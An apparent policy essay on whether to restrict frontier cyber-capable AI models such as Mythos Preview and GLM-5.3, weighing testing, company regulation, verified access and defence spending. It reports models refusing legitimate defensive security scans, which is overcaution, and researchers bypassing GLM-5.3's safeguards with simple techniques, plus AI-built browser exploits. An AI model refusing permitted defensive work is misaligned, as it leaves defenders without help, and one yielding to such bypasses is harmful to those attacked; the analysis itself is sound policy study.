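AISI argues that the lag matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed-weight models have a new ability, defenders with access to them can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a version without the same safeguards.

Anthropic's researchers say this happened with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open-weight model arrived, about five months after the announcement. Anthropic is judging its own programme here. After a vulnerability is found, the software's developer still has to write a repair, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

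Organisations can be very slow to install patches. The think tank IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed patches at least once a month. Nearly half said they had too few staff or too little expertise, and about as many worried about stopping their machines. Some older equipment will never get a patch because its maker no longer supports it.

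A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If defenders find flaws at a steady rate during a window of L months, and each repair takes d months to reach users, the share of those flaws repaired before the window closes is

(L − d) / L

| Time for a repair to reach users | 4-month window | 7-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 57% |
| 1 month | 75% | 86% |

On these assumptions, cutting the patching delay from three months to one protects more systems than extending the window from four months to seven. A restriction and faster patching also work better together, since extra months help little if nobody installs the patches.

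Publishing a repair can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For each release, the model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six releases from mid-September to late October, at about $1,000 of computing each. The whole project cost over $100,000, mostly for preparation that a real attacker might partly avoid. To get past Firefox's other protections, the attacks on the latest versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published.

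A similar effort against Chrome failed. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since an attempt with better instructions or a newer model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

The other argument for restricting the leading model is that new abilities usually appear there first, so officials who watch it learn what cheaper models will probably be able to do several months later. A finding about the leading model is therefore useful even to people who never use that model, provided they treat the finding as a warning about a level of ability and not only about a product.

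In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox responds to people who dismissed Mythos because earlier models could do similar things. Fox argues that calling an ability old because another model had it four months ago is evidence of how fast the field is moving. Fox also doubted that a company would hold back a model that may have cost over $1 billion to train just to attract attention. That argument is weaker if Anthropic was short of computing power to serve customers, as the Financial Times reported.

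Deciding whether to restrict a model requires guessing how long other models will take to match it, and the guesses for Mythos differed widely. In April, IAPS expected a Chinese model at the level of Mythos by November or sooner. Fox thought one to two years was more realistic for an open-weight model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August.

### What the restrictions miss

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) appeared two weeks after the export order. Uren understood the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to have stopped believing that anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands, and he agreed with them. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also wanted the debate to move on from denying attackers the best models. Saxe's list of worrying uses includes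 writing malware and running long romance and investment scams, neither of which requires the best model.

Uren's claim was premature, since GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated company network. Saxe's argument holds up better because it concerns what ordinary criminals need. By autumn, however, both arguments were closer to correct about network attacks too. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

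Equivalent models do get some scrutiny, though critics often say they go unwatched. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also tested the model, but nobody was required to act on the results. The model refused none of the hacking tasks or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result is consistent with Epoch AI's experience of building the Firefox attacks without any refusals.

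Some defenders never get access to the restricted model, and others get a version whose safeguards refuse their work. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Fable 5 flagged a request for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker. GPT-5.6 Sol also refused some of the team's security requests. An earlier letter from the same publisher, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, describes a similar problem at Hugging Face, whose staff had to use GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on their own systems. These two cases show that restrictions have hindered real defensive work, but not how often this happens. The stricter classifier that Anthropic had to adopt to get Fable 5 back online probably made the problem worse.

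The restrictions also affect organizations unevenly. The June order shut off Anthropic's products but left competitors free to sell models with comparable abilities. Access was also uneven under the voluntary arrangement in April. Fox found that no known member of Project Glasswing came from Europe or any other "middle power", meaning a country that is unlikely to build its own leading models. IAPS noted that the known members didn't include the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell, though Anthropic had not published the full list. Mythos Preview also cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, which made it too expensive for many volunteers who maintain open-source software.

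Finally, a restriction on a named model can stay in force after the reason for it is gone. In the simple model, each month the restriction continues after an equivalent model appears adds to the burden without adding any benefit. A rule that names a product doesn't end automatically at that point, because the product itself hasn't changed. An expiry date would help, as would a requirement to test the leading open-weight models every few months and lift the restriction when one matches the named model.

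The evidence supports the restriction on Mythos Preview better than it supports the June order. Mythos had a real lead at writing exploits, an open-weight model took nearly five months to come close, and defenders used at least some of that time. The June order came after a demonstration that eight other models could repeat, and the order interrupted defensive work while it was in force.

### Lambert's reconsideration

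Everything above assumes that attackers would do substantial harm with a model like Mythos. If h is small, even a long lag prevents little harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has questioned the assumption of substantial harm most directly.

Lambert's view changed over the year. In April, he argued against restricting open models in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, but admitted that Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares because the danger to computer infrastructure was real. In June, after the export order, Lambert and Xu (2026) warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that the new appetite for regulation might lead to a ban on open models. In early October, he went further, citing the lack of visible harm from GLM-5.3 and writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April.

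A run of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, including the PHP flaws, along with much criticism. In his post of 30 October, Lambert looked up what people had predicted. Rob Wiblin, the podcast host, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Lambert thought such language had exaggerated the danger and shaped how the federal government saw the model. He was less critical of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had predicted chaos from a flood of new exploits. Lambert observed that the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products.

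Lambert largely kept his claim but had doubts about the word "fine". He thinks it suits people who, like him, already expected AI to bring difficulties, but understates the change for anyone who didn't. He now expects an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software. He thinks people are good at muddling through problems like this, and he gave more credit to the safety researchers who had described a new era of instability without predicting catastrophe. He also admitted he isn't a security expert.

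His comparison doesn't account for the nearly five months that defenders spent using Mythos and similar models to search for flaws before GLM-5.3 reached the public. If Mythos had been released with open weights in April, attackers could have used it on software that nobody had searched that way. A quiet September is therefore some evidence that the warnings were too strong, but it would also be expected if the preparation had worked. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare attacks on software that Glasswing's members had searched with attacks on similar software that they hadn't, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

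### One test for every model

The most direct alternative is to give every capable model the same tests, whether its weights are open or closed, and base duties on the results. CAISI already does part of this. It tested Kimi K3 on the same exploit benchmark as the leading closed-weight models, without needing Moonshot's permission. IAPS wants Congress to fund CAISI properly and have it run joint evaluations with the NSA, the Department of Energy and the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. Its reason is that most of what was known about Mythos came from Anthropic.

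One difficulty is measurement. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported industry-wide confusion in June over how to measure AI risk, and test results differ with the harness and token budget. But evaluators could start with a few tasks, as Anterola and colleagues proposed with "The Last Ones", and publish the harness and budget with each score. They would have to repeat the tests often, including after fine-tuning. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so an evaluator who tested only models trained from scratch would have missed it.

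Open-weight models pose a harder problem because they can't be recalled after release, whatever they score. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi makes this objection to a bill that would have placed expensive duties on the leading closed-weight developers and, in practice, none on open models. He argues that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks, including hacking, if it lets anyone upload any model regardless of what officials have found.

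Developers can still have open-weight models tested before releasing the weights. Axios reported that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for security work, which shows that an open-weight developer will sometimes accept a pause. But CAISI took longer than that to assess GLM-5.2, and a foreign developer might refuse to wait at all. Even if the weights came out before testing finished, a public result would be useful because defenders would learn from it that they had no time left to prepare.

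### Regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law should apply to large developers rather than particular models. In their example, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could range from disclosure to something like the supervision of nuclear plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on most of these duties but think some meaningful disclosure is warranted.

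Regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. With financial products, they supervise the bank, since its mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight. Fable 5 is more like a financial product because its danger depended on classifiers that Anthropic could change at any time. Its risk changed in June although the underlying model didn't.

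Rules that apply to companies would also avoid arguments about where one model ends and another begins, such as whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model or two. A covered developer would report regularly on any major new capability in anything it was training, storing or selling, regardless of what each checkpoint was called. The rules could also cover dangers that aren't tied to a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a foreign government stealing a training method.

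Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that triggers based on dangerous capabilities give developers a reason not to look for them, since finding one brings new duties. This worry became more concrete in 2026, when Anthropic published unusually detailed evidence about Mythos and officials then used its warnings to justify acting against its products. There is no public evidence that another developer has tested less as a result. Government testing reduces the problem because the developer no longer decides whether anyone tests for these capabilities.

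Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one if a company splits its spending between subsidiaries to stay below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a more serious weakness, which is that rules for the biggest spenders will miss dangerous abilities that spread to models well behind the frontier. They reply that the leading companies will still pose their own risks and need rules, but say they don't have "any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else.

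That reply was reasonable in July 2025, when the spread of such abilities was a prospect. It is less satisfying now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Company regulation looks like a good replacement for orders that name one American product, but it can't be the main answer to open-weight models from developers abroad. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to Lawfare, which would presumably be one of the covered companies.)

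### Access for verified users

OpenAI and Anthropic now give vetted security professionals stronger models or fewer refusals than the general public gets. This restricts access by user instead of by product, so a new model's release doesn't cut off defenders or let in attackers.

In the simple model, vetting reduces c. Suppose it removes 80% of the cost to defenders and users without helping attackers. With the same invented figures, the total cost over seven months falls from $140 million to $28 million, and the restriction breaks even at a lag of about 17 days instead of 2.8 months. A restriction with verified access can therefore be worthwhile even when competitors are close behind, if the vetting is cheap and works.

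Deciding who passes the vetting is the difficult part. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the Mythos arrangement. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. Z.ai had a competing model to promote, but Moussouris, who had no such interest, had already made the same complaint about Mythos 5. Critics of Z.ai replied that its own safeguards would be harder to enforce once people could download and alter the model.

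Widening the programme would answer part of the complaint. IAPS proposes a version of Project Glasswing for industrial equipment, run by the US national laboratories with AI developers and equipment makers. It also suggests giving universities research grants that include access to stronger models, so they can find and repair flaws in open-source software. Neither proposal would do much for a hospital in Germany, whose government would have to negotiate access with Washington or the developer, as Fox recommends.

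### Overseeing whole systems

A model does damage through the tools, passwords and network connections people give it. EHO Musings, a newsletter, argues that the real security boundary is where a model meets the rest of the system, not inside the model. On this view, training a model to behave well helps, but the system should make forbidden actions impossible without approval. The newsletter compares this with earthquakes, where people who built badly in a known earthquake zone share the blame when their buildings collapse.

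Evidence about harnesses supports assessing a model and its harness together. IAPS cites an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, completed simulated attacks with a purpose-built harness and did better than larger models without one. An overseer who looked only at the model's name would have had no reason to expect this.

Oversight of systems can't do much about attackers, who build their systems privately and don't intend to show them to inspectors. The agent platforms used in the Taiwan breach were free to download, and restricting them would affect a huge amount of ordinary software. Oversight can do a lot about accidents at organisations that follow the law, and some of the most serious incidents of 2026 were accidents. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the recent testing failures at leading developers on badly built test environments,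 which years-old security standards would have prevented. Thallam suggests that Congress could require developers to report such incidents. That might have helped Hugging Face learn sooner who had broken into its systems, but only once OpenAI itself had noticed.

### Spending on defence

Once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can exploit it, whatever model they use. Spending on these defences therefore doesn't require knowing which model is ahead or how long its lead will last. Ball and Ramakrishnan think massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be amply justified if dangerous abilities spread widely.

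IAPS makes the most detailed spending proposals. It wants the US government to fund finding and fixing flaws in open-source software, modelled on a German programme that pays both the researchers who find flaws and the volunteers who repair them. It also proposes securing funding for the public vulnerability databases, restoring money for a centre that helps state and local governments share warnings, and using federal purchasing rules to reward software that is safer from the start. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using its model, so there is room for more funding.

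In a commentary for CEPA, James Lewis doubts that this can be enough. He argues that there are too many vulnerabilities to patch and that the leading cyber powers have probably had abilities like those of Mythos for years. He expects less capable states and criminals to benefit most. He thinks the best defence is to make attacks riskier for attackers by disrupting their networks, policing them more aggressively and punishing states by means short of force.

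Defenders can make attacks harder without fixing every flaw, though Lewis is right that patching won't reach everything. After Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 had used against Firefox, Mozilla repaired it, which should make later attacks of this kind harder. Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Both measures cost far less than rebuilding old industrial equipment. Policing may well deserve more money too, though it works poorly against people whose own governments protect them.

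Of the alternatives, spending on defences most deserves the effort now going into disputes over particular products, because its benefits last after open-weight models catch up. However, it works more slowly than a restriction, which can start within hours. Where a model has a real lead of several months, restricting it while funding defences is likely to do more good than either measure alone.

### Facts and costs

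Many of the disagreements are about measurable facts, and better data would bring reasonable people closer together on them. People disagree about how long the lag is for long network attacks, how much damage attackers would do with a model like Mythos, and what share of the flaws Glasswing found now have a fix installed. They also disagree about whether Amazon's bypass exposed anything new, which a few weeks of testing on harder targets could probably have settled.

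Perfect data wouldn't settle other disagreements. Suppose everyone accepted that a restriction would save American banks $350 million and cost European hospitals $140 million because they couldn't use the model to protect themselves. The restriction would save more than it cost, but the hospitals would still have a fair complaint that no benchmark could resolve. Benchmarks also couldn't settle whether taxpayers or software companies should pay for repairs, or whether a developer that reports a danger openly should lose sales while a competitor that discloses less doesn't.

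*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the Trump administration has regularly blocked releases without specifying its criteria. Without stated criteria, a company can't tell whether officials disagree with its evidence or have simply decided that the company should bear the burden of a blocked release.

Companies tend to prefer rules that burden someone else. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI developers or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months, as Lawfare recounts. Z.ai, which gives its model weights away, says restricted access is unfair to small defenders. Either side could be right about the risks, but both have a stake in who bears the burden of reducing them.
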